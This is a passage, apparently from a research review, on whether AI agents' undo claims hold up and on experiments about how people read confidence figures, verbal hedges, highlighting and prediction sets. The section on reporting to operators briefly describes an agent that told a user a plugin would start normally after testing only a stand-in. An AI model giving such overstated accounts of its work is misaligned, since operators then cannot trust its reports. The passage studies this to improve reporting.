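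In a database test, the agent created a table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly how it was before the agent started, but it also deleted the new row, a loss that a before-and-after comparison would have missed. In a browser test, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in plain text boxes in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the difference may not be due to Safari itself.

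Waghmare and Sufi chose these few prepared cases to test specific claims. The cases show that a standard undo can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. Changes in the tests also happened one after another, whereas in real use a colleague might be typing while the agent restores a file.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, the existence of an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. A trustworthy claim that "this can be undone" needs five things:

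- a saved copy of the relevant earlier state
- permission to put that state back
- a recovery method that somebody has tested
- protection for work done since
- no irreversible effects outside the system

Suppose a lender's agent replaces an applicant's correct salary with an old one and then sends a refusal. The agent can safely restore the salary if it kept the previous value, still has permission to edit the record, uses a tested method and first checks that nobody has changed the record since. The refusal is harder to undo because the applicant may already have read it and taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. The lender can only send a correction and reconsider the application, and if it doesn't notice the error, the applicant will have to appeal.

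### What to tell the operator

Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of success state the version it applies to, the conditions the agent tested, the evidence and what remains unchecked. One agent in their study had tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. An accurate report would have given the stand-in result and said that the agent had not yet tried the real program. Such a report still states what the agent achieved, which matters because an agent could otherwise avoid false claims by reporting almost nothing.

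A report can cover undo in the same way. Here is how the lender's agent might improve three of its messages.

| Vague report | More useful report |
|---|---|
| "Salary updated." | "Changed the salary on file from $48,000 to $41,000, using last year's payslip. I kept the old figure and can restore it if nobody edits the record first." |
| "All checks complete." | "The identity check passed. The income check failed twice, so I skipped it." |
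| "Applicant notified." | "Sent the refusal at 14:05. I can't recall it, but I can draft a correction." |

The first message would let a loan officer notice that the agent had used an old payslip. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether reports like these lead to better decisions.

The closest test with people is in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which compares an interface called TaskVM with an ordinary chat interface. TaskVM is designed to show what the user wants changed, what must stay the same and what the applications currently display. It marks actions that it can't undo, and a separate model checks fresh screenshots before the interface shows a task as complete. In the study, 37 people used both interfaces to supervise recordings of an agent at work. They rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and 11 of them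 used the rollback function with TaskVM, compared with two with chat.

However, people's corrections succeeded equally often with both interfaces, in 12 of 35 scored attempts. The researchers treat this as a check that neither version of the experiment was easier, but it also gives no sign that feeling more in control led to better corrections. In separate automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in only four of six trials. People may take more risks when they can see a rollback button, so the interface should also show how often rollback has worked for that kind of action.

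## Experiments with people: how words and numbers for uncertainty are read

A confidence estimate can be accurate and still mislead its reader. Suppose the lender's AI estimates a 71% chance that an applicant will repay, but tells loan officers only that the applicant is "likely to repay". One officer may take that to mean 60% and another 90%. Intelligence agencies and psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed.

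### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a founder of the office that produced the estimate, what odds that meant. Kent had in mind 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

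Kent told this story in 1964 in *Words of Estimative Probability*, which proposed a fixed vocabulary. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12. Analysts would use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and would never strengthen it with a word like "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. They added that many readers were poets too, and would miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the analyst chose it. Kent conceded this and deplored it. According to a later introduction to the essay, the effort did not succeed.

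A survey from the same period shows which words readers already agreed on. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put percentages on common expressions. For "probably", 90% of the analysts chose a figure within 10 points of the most common answer, 75%. Only 49% came that close to the most common answer for "serious possibility". Kent had listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", but only 55% of analysts came close to the most common reading of "believe". Policy officers tended to assign lower odds to the same words than analysts did. Even the agreement on "probably" is loose, because the range from 65% to 85% includes both applicants the lender would refuse and applicants it would accept.

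### The climate panel's vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted a fixed vocabulary for its reports. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood these terms as the panel intended. In the study, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on a panel report and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time.

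Across the four terms, only 6% of readers' ranges fell entirely within the panel's in the group without the table, and 13.5% in the group with it. This is a strict test, since someone who took "likely" to mean 60% to 90% would fail it. But readers' best estimates were often outside the panel's ranges too, and they erred towards 50%, so readers thought the panel was less sure than it was.

A larger experiment tested putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Almost 11,000 people, answering in 17 languages, read eight sentences either in this form or in the panel's usual form with the table supplied (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% understood the panel's meaning with words alone and 40% with numbers added. The gain was largest for the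 extreme terms. According to an account from Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people had read one "very likely" statement as meaning about 70%, and adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for such terms.

Even so, 60% of people gave an estimate that didn't match a definition printed in front of them. Budescu told SciDev.Net that people's own views about the climate may have influenced their answers, although the instructions asked only what the authors meant. A loan officer's dislike of an applicant might similarly influence how they read "71%". Combining the AI's estimate with one's own knowledge can be sensible, but the officer should know what the estimate is before adjusting it.

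One IPCC author saw no need for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and raised no serious objection. That is weak evidence, since people who misread a phrase usually don't know that they have. Kent's board hadn't objected to "serious possibility" either.

The definitions can also be changed to fit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, worked out ranges from the meanings that American participants gave to each term. The table compares one of their two sets of ranges with the official lists they examined.

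| Phrase | Climate panel | US National Intelligence Council | British Defence Intelligence | From readers' own usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5–20% | Under 10% ("highly unlikely") | 0–15% |

The two intelligence services work closely together but define every phrase differently. The lender's 71% is "likely" in three of the columns, but there is no word for it in the British list, which leaves a gap between 70% and 75%.

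Ho and colleagues tested the reader-based ranges on British and Australian participants. Between 40% and 50% of best estimates fell within them, compared with about 26% for the panel's ranges, even though these participants had the panel's table. Some of that gain comes from widening the ranges for the extreme terms, so more estimates fall within them. A drawback of the new definitions is that if "likely" starts at 40%, a report can call something likely when it will probably not happen.

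*Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the 2009 data and found that negative wording also made readers' judgements worse. This is some reason to write "likely to default" instead of "unlikely to repay", although several of the negative sentences in the experiment were double negatives, which are hard to read anyway.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that people noticed when figures were presented as uncertain, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly. This matters because organisations may hesitate to disclose uncertainty for fear of losing trust. The five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people in total and used facts about topics such as immigration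 and global warming. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, not as a numerical range. This may be because a range shows how wrong the figure could be, while a general warning leaves readers to guess. The experiments used published facts about the world, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot that hedges one answer and not the next.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

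Small changes in a chatbot's wording can greatly change how many people accept its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions when the answers began with different phrases. 4% relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so chance could explain the exact order of similar phrases, but not the difference between 4% and 96%.

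Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, compared two ways of hedging. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source, including web searches. Three of the four groups also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing produced in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

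| What people saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure" on half the answers | 73% | 90% | 48% | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear" on half the answers | 68% | 89% | 40% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 74% | 78% | 65% | – |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly improved overall accuracy compared with no hedges, but impersonal ones ("It's not clear") did not. This does not show that first-person hedges improve accuracy more than impersonal ones, because the only significant difference between those two groups was in willingness to use the system. People also did at least as well without the AI, which is unsurprising because half of its answers were wrong.

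The results for individual answers suggest that the two wordings work differently. When the AI was wrong and hedged, people were right 52% of the time with the first-person wording and 48% with the impersonal one. When it was wrong and didn't hedge, the gap was larger, at 44% and 33%. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made people more suspicious of the others. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned its own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. These explanations fit the results, because a weakness in the system is a reason to doubt all its answers, while a hard question is a reason to doubt only one. This comparison is exploratory and needs a new experiment to confirm it.

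If this result holds up, a developer should use the first person for gaps in the model's training data and impersonal wording for problems in a single file. Neither hedge made people think the system was less trustworthy in general, but the first-person wording made them less willing to use it. That reluctance could be sensible if the system is wrong half the time, but harmful if it is nearly always right.

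### What readers infer from an explanation

Most chatbot answers contain no phrase as clear as "I'm not sure", so readers have to judge from the explanation how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' judgements with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of internal confidence. Each of 301 people read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

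The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not detectably better at spotting doubtful answers.

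A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and was long, short or a single sentence with no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Readers responded to the wording as intended. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence). Adding reasons to an answer may therefore raise readers' confidence in it whether or not it is correct. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may add to the problem, since developers tune models towards answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer ones.

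They then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by reanalyzing their existing data and keeping only the cases where the two agreed, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer with low internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This probably understates the benefit of matching, because the participants had seen many uninformative hedges. People using a system with reliable hedges could learn to take them more seriously.

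However, matching did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects and had only the AI's answer to rely on. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader has another source to check, as Kim and colleagues' participants did when they could search the web, and as a loan officer does when they can ask for a payslip.

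### Hedges in other languages

A phrase that makes English speakers cautious may not have the same effect in translation. *Lost in translation?*, a study of the climate panel's terms for uncertainty, found that Chinese readers' interpretations varied more than British readers' and were further from the official definitions.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, looked for a similar effect with AI. They first had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer exam questions and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer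 up.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| The two multiplied together | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the bilingual participants also relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese, so the extra hedging did not necessarily make it safer. Hedging is common in everyday Japanese, so a Japanese "maybe" may convey politeness as much as doubt. A developer who tested a warning only in English would overestimate how well it worked in Japanese.

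The bottom row is Rathi and colleagues' measure of the risk of overreliance. They calculated it, rather than observing it directly, by combining people's choices on geography trivia with a model's errors on exam questions and assuming that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. The comparison between languages is more informative than the percentages. Rathi and colleagues also report that people relied even more on plain replies, with no expression of certainty or doubt, than on strongly worded ones, so a model that leaves out its doubts will usually seem sure.

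Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments with much more capable ones, so the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong has probably changed. The findings about readers may last longer, because any model can write "I'm not sure" or a long explanation. But Kim and colleagues collected their data in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and people who have used chatbots daily since then may have learned to ignore hedges or to look out for them. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments with current models and experienced users.

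### Words, numbers or both

In favor of words, Ho and colleagues note that most people prefer to express uncertainty with them because they feel more natural. An exact figure, they add, can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Words also fit into the sentences a chatbot already writes. Kim and colleagues point out that numbers are often hard to understand, even for experts. Numbers can also lend authority to bad estimates, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfident percentages in Sánchez's test.

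Numbers let people compare estimates and check them later. An auditor can check the calibration of percentages, but not of "a serious possibility" unless somebody has defined it. Ho and colleagues suggest that people avoid numbers partly because numbers make their errors visible. In Budescu's experiment, adding numbers also made people's interpretations more alike across 17 languages.

Words alone would not explain the refused loan. By most of the official definitions, a 71% chance makes the applicant "likely to repay", which would be baffling in a refusal letter. The letter would explain the decision if it said, "We estimate a 71% chance that you will repay, and we require at least 80%."

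Budescu recommends giving a numerical range with every likelihood term, which serves both readers who prefer words and readers who want figures. He also recommends that the ranges not overlap and that writers narrow them when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)". Hughes and colleagues propose giving officials an AI's confidence in standard intelligence wording. Adding numerical ranges would improve that proposal, since officials may interpret the wording differently.

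The evidence for giving both words and numbers comes from the climate experiments, because the AI experiments above tested only words. To test this directly with AI, researchers would show people the same answers from a current model, labelled "likely", "70%" or "likely (70%)", and ask how often they expect such answers to be right. The test should include answers the model gets wrong and cases where the reader has good reason to disagree.

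## Experiments with people: whether showing confidence improves decisions

A loan officer who understands "71%" as the developer intended still has to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or take time to check it. Whether the figure helps with that decision depends on how reliable it is, how much harm an error would do, and how long checking takes.

### When to check an answer

It is worth checking an answer when

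chance of error × cost of an unnoticed error > cost of checking.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. A check finds any error but counts as a loss of 1, and an unnoticed error counts as a loss of 4. The officer should then check any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong, which means any answer with a calibrated confidence below 75%. Here are the results for four perfectly calibrated systems.

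| Stated confidence | Best policy | Cost of checks | Cost of unnoticed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all 100 | Check everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80% for half, 60% for half | Check the 60% half | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 95% for half, 45% for half | Check the 45% half | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 100% for 70, 0% for 30 | Check the 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Accepting every answer would cost 120. The system that always reports 70% confidence saves the officer no effort, because anyone who knew its overall record would check every answer anyway. Confidence scores save effort when they discriminate, meaning that they tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

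Calibration still matters to an officer who takes the figures at face value. If the system in the third row showed 99% and 80% instead of 95% and 45%, both figures would be above the 75% cut-off. The officer would check nothing and the cost would be 120, which is worse than having no figures. An officer who had kept a record of past results would know that the "80%" answers are wrong more than half the time, and could still reduce the cost to 60.

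Even good confidence figures don't help when the stakes are very high or very low. Figures of 95% and 45% change the best policy only if an unnoticed error is between about 1.8 and 20 times as bad as having to do a check. The officer should accept everything below that range and check everything above it.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information as how much it lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected loss. In the third row that is 40, though real people may gain less. Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by accuracy alone, because that treats all errors as equally serious. Most of the experiments below measure accuracy, so they could miss this kind of benefit. The officer who checks half the answers lets two or three errors through, while the officer who checks everything lets none through but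 spends far more on checking.

### When the user knows something too

A cut-off is the best policy if the AI's calibrated confidence is the officer's only information. But people are often involved because they may know something the AI doesn't. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that calibrated confidence can then prevent even a rational person from making the best decisions. The paper assumes that someone who would lend at given levels of their own and the AI's confidence would also lend if either were higher.

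The earlier lender example shows how this goes wrong. The lender gains $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, so it needs a chance of repayment above 80%. Suppose its past applicants fall into four groups of equal size.

| | Officer was doubtful | Officer was confident |
|---|---|---|
| AI said 60% | 30% repaid | 90% repaid |
| AI said 80% | 84% repaid | 76% repaid |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of applicants in the first row and 80% in the second repaid. The officer's judgement is also informative, since 83% repaid when the officer was confident and 57% when the officer was doubtful. Yet the most profitable policy is to lend to the groups with repayment rates of 90% and 84% and refuse the other two. Under this policy, a confident officer lends when the AI's estimate is 60% and refuses when it is 80%, which looks absurd. With one applicant from each group,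 the policy has an expected profit of $700, compared with $500 for the best policy that never treats higher confidence as a reason to refuse.

The AI's figures here are right on average, but wrong both for the applicants the officer trusts and for those the officer doubts. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose "human-aligned calibration", which means that the outcome never becomes less likely as the AI's confidence, the person's or both increase. They show that calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence achieves this. For applicants the officer was confident about, the AI would then give 90% and 76%. The system must record the officer's judgement before giving its own. The proof shows that such conflicts can occur, but not how common they are.

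The same researchers tested the idea with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each round of a card game, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI but saw different selections of cards. In the worst-aligned group, when the pile had fewer red cards than the AI's confidence implied, the game tended to show players more of the red ones, so the cards they saw misled them.

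When their first guess wasn't the best bet, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best bet at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. The effect is large, but the game was designed to produce a conflict. Recalibrating the AI to fit the worst-aligned group's confidence improved that group's choices by only about 2 percentage points.

### Following the figure

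Many people follow an AI's stated confidence even when it is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on ten of them. On eight puzzles the AI's stated confidence matched its advice, with high confidence when it was right or low confidence when it was wrong. On seven the confidence was mismatched, either low for right advice or high for wrong advice, and on five it was medium. With the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by 2 on the mismatched ones.

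Fregosi and colleagues call the matched cases "calibrated" because they judge each answer on its own, but even a perfectly calibrated system gives some right answers with low confidence. Their two cases are closer to perfect and reversed discrimination, since high confidence always meant a right answer on the matched puzzles and a wrong one on the mismatched puzzles. The 18-point difference shows how much people's results depend on high confidence going with right answers. It is little evidence of how people would do with a system whose confidence figures are all somewhat too high. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order, so the matched puzzles may have been easier to improve on.

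Low confidence can cause disuse. When people first answered wrongly and the AI suggested the right answer, they mostly accepted it if the AI's confidence was high and mostly rejected it if the AI's confidence was low. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4), but gave matched and mismatched advice similar ratings (2.21 and 2.09). A developer who chose a confidence display by user ratings would therefore reward confidence much more than accuracy.

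In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied how closely an AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photos, with three options each time. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence differed between them.

| Average stated confidence | Advice people adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI | People who noticed the mismatch |
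|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

An error of 10 points in either direction reduced the benefit to people by roughly 40%, and most didn't notice the error. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and overall results didn't significantly improve.

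These people came to trust the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. They could instead have subtracted 10 points from each confidence figure. A developer who knows that a system overstates its confidence should therefore correct the figures rather than publish them with a warning.

People can underuse an AI even when they know its record. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, someone who copied every answer would have scored about 76%. The more confident people were in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI. This makes sense only if confidence is a good guide to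 accuracy, and their initial answers were wrong 63% of the time.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may have little effect on its users. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Adding an explanation of the AI's uncertainty made no detectable difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI.

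The display format can affect decisions, though not always in the same direction. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose replies to customer emails from a list that an AI had ranked. Half saw a decimal beside each reply and half saw a traffic light. In two of the ten emails, the right reply was second on the list.

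| Scores of the top two replies | Traffic lights | Right with decimals | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light discouraged people from choosing the right reply to the first email, and that two yellow lights led them to seriously consider both replies to the second. Two emails are too few to settle which format is better. Every participant saw a confidence display, so the experiment also can't show whether either format was better than no display.

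### Marking the doubtful parts

A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, and a single confidence score for the whole answer doesn't tell the reader which ones to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty. In the experiment, 192 people saw eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could click on links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

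| | No marking | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%* |
| Clicked on a link | 56% | No clear change | 32%* | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34% | No clear change | 25%* | No clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no marking. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, but it did not make them noticeably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. One possible reason is that shading a few words makes the unshaded words look reliable.

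People checked outside sources less when the steps were marked. By the checking rule, this is an improvement if they still check the answers that are likely to be wrong, and there is some sign that they did. People who saw marked steps searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, while the group with no marking showed no significant difference between the two. People who saw marked steps were also right about as often as that group despite checking less. But they took about as long over each question, so there is no evidence that the marking saved time.

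None of the three displays significantly improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the model's uncertainty scores were often overconfident, and better scores might have helped more. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores were token probabilities, while the step and whole-answer scores came from asking the model how sure it was, and only the step scores came with a diagram. The results therefore apply to these three designs, not to scores for words, steps and whole answers in general.

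Readers may need help deciding what to check first. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long AI answers and highlight anything that seemed uncertain. Some were suspicious of very specific details, others of vague ones, and some couldn't tell whether they doubted a passage. The researchers then built a tool that ranks the doubtful passages, gives reasons for doubting each one and suggests what to do about it. They compared it with ordinary confidence markings in a test with 18 people who could check only a limited amount. With the tool, people checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The study is small, but because it limited how much people could check, it is closer to the loan officer's problem than most.

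More information about uncertainty isn't necessarily better. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice from an AI with no, moderate or high amounts of uncertainty information. The moderate and high amounts both improved participants' understanding of the AI and reduced the mental effort the task required, and both effects were linked to more appropriate reliance. The high amount did not make the AI seem more transparent.

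Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of uncertainty information works best. But the advantage they describe over a high amount is in perceived transparency, which did not explain how appropriately people relied on the AI. The experiment supports giving clinicians some uncertainty information more strongly than it supports stopping at a moderate amount.

### Hiding doubtful text

A system could remove a doubtful claim instead of marking it. Do and Geyer (2025) tested this in *Hide or Highlight* with 148 IBM employees, who read short biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the facts in each biography were wrong. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

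| Treatment of the wrong facts | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unmarked | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Left plain, with the right facts highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Replaced with "[..]" | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Made vaguer | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

For example, the vaguer version of "moving to Paris in 1950" is "moving to another country in the 1950s". People judged significantly better when the wrong facts were missing or vague than when they were highlighted, but neither removing the facts nor making them vaguer was significantly better than leaving the text alone. Highlighting did worst, which is surprising because every highlighted fact really was wrong. This may be partly because fewer people in that group opened Wikipedia, though that difference could be due to chance.

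The experiment gives hiding an unusual advantage. Human annotators had already identified the wrong facts, and the researchers corrected the edited text by hand, so the system removed nearly all the errors and hardly anything true. Hiding statements known to be false makes sense, but a real system can only estimate whether each claim is true. If it hid every claim with a 30% chance of being wrong, 70% of what it hid would be true, and readers couldn't check or recover any of it. Readers would also trust the remaining text more, including the errors the system missed.

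Hiding an uncertain claim can also remove the one thing a person could correct. If the lender's AI had low confidence in the old salary figure and left it out of the refusal letter, the applicant would never learn that the figure was wrong. Making the claim vaguer has the same drawback, because the applicant can't check "your recorded income" against a payslip without seeing the amount.

### Offering several answers

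A system can also show uncertainty by giving more than one answer. A prediction set is a list of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction. Hullman and colleagues use the example of a doctor who receives a photo of a patient's skin and the output of an image model. To build 90% sets for this doctor, a developer would take the following steps.

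1. Take some cases that the model wasn't trained on and whose diagnosis is known, for example 99 of them.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th lowest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis the model considers at least 15% likely.

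If the model gives 60% to melanoma, 25% to psoriasis, 10% to eczema and 5% to a fungal infection, the doctor sees "melanoma or psoriasis". The list is guaranteed to include the true diagnosis with at least 90% probability if the new patient is drawn from the same population as the 99 earlier ones. The score of the true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90, and therefore on the list, is at least 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated, but poor probabilities make the lists longer.

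The hit rate is an average over patients, and Hullman and colleagues note that even researchers sometimes mistake it for a guarantee about each one. A system could reach 90% by being right for nearly all the easy cases and wrong for many of the hard ones. In one test in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a method designed to give longer lists in the cases where the model was least reliable had an average hit rate of 91%, but its lists contained the right answer in only about 75% of those cases. Even the average hit rate is no longer guaranteed if new patients differ from the earlier ones.

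Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence, for example as a person or a place. One group had no help, and another always saw the model's top three answers. The third saw conformal sets, which varied in length and contained the correct answer about as often as the top three did.

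On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than those in either other group. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for those who always saw three answers. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer, which indicated fairly high model confidence. Sets did not consistently make people faster. People chose an answer from the set about as often as its stated hit rate justified, for instance 92% of the time when the hit rate was 92%.

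However, nobody in the trial saw the model's best answer with a percentage beside it, so the result doesn't show that sets work better than an ordinary confidence figure. On two of the tasks, the model alone did better than people with its help. Its top answer was right for 67% of the emotions, 8 percentage points more than people achieved with the sets. That fits Hullman and colleagues' argument that automating a decision should give the best results when a person has no information beyond what the model has. The argument applies to someone who sees only the same Reddit comment as the model, but not to a doctor who can learn more by examining the patient.

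A set also doesn't show which of its answers are more likely, and the checking rule depends on that information. Our doctor would probably act differently if the chance of melanoma were 60% rather than 16%, but the set could be the same in both cases. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant will repay, the only set that expresses doubt is "yes or no", which is less useful to a loan officer than a probability such as 71%.

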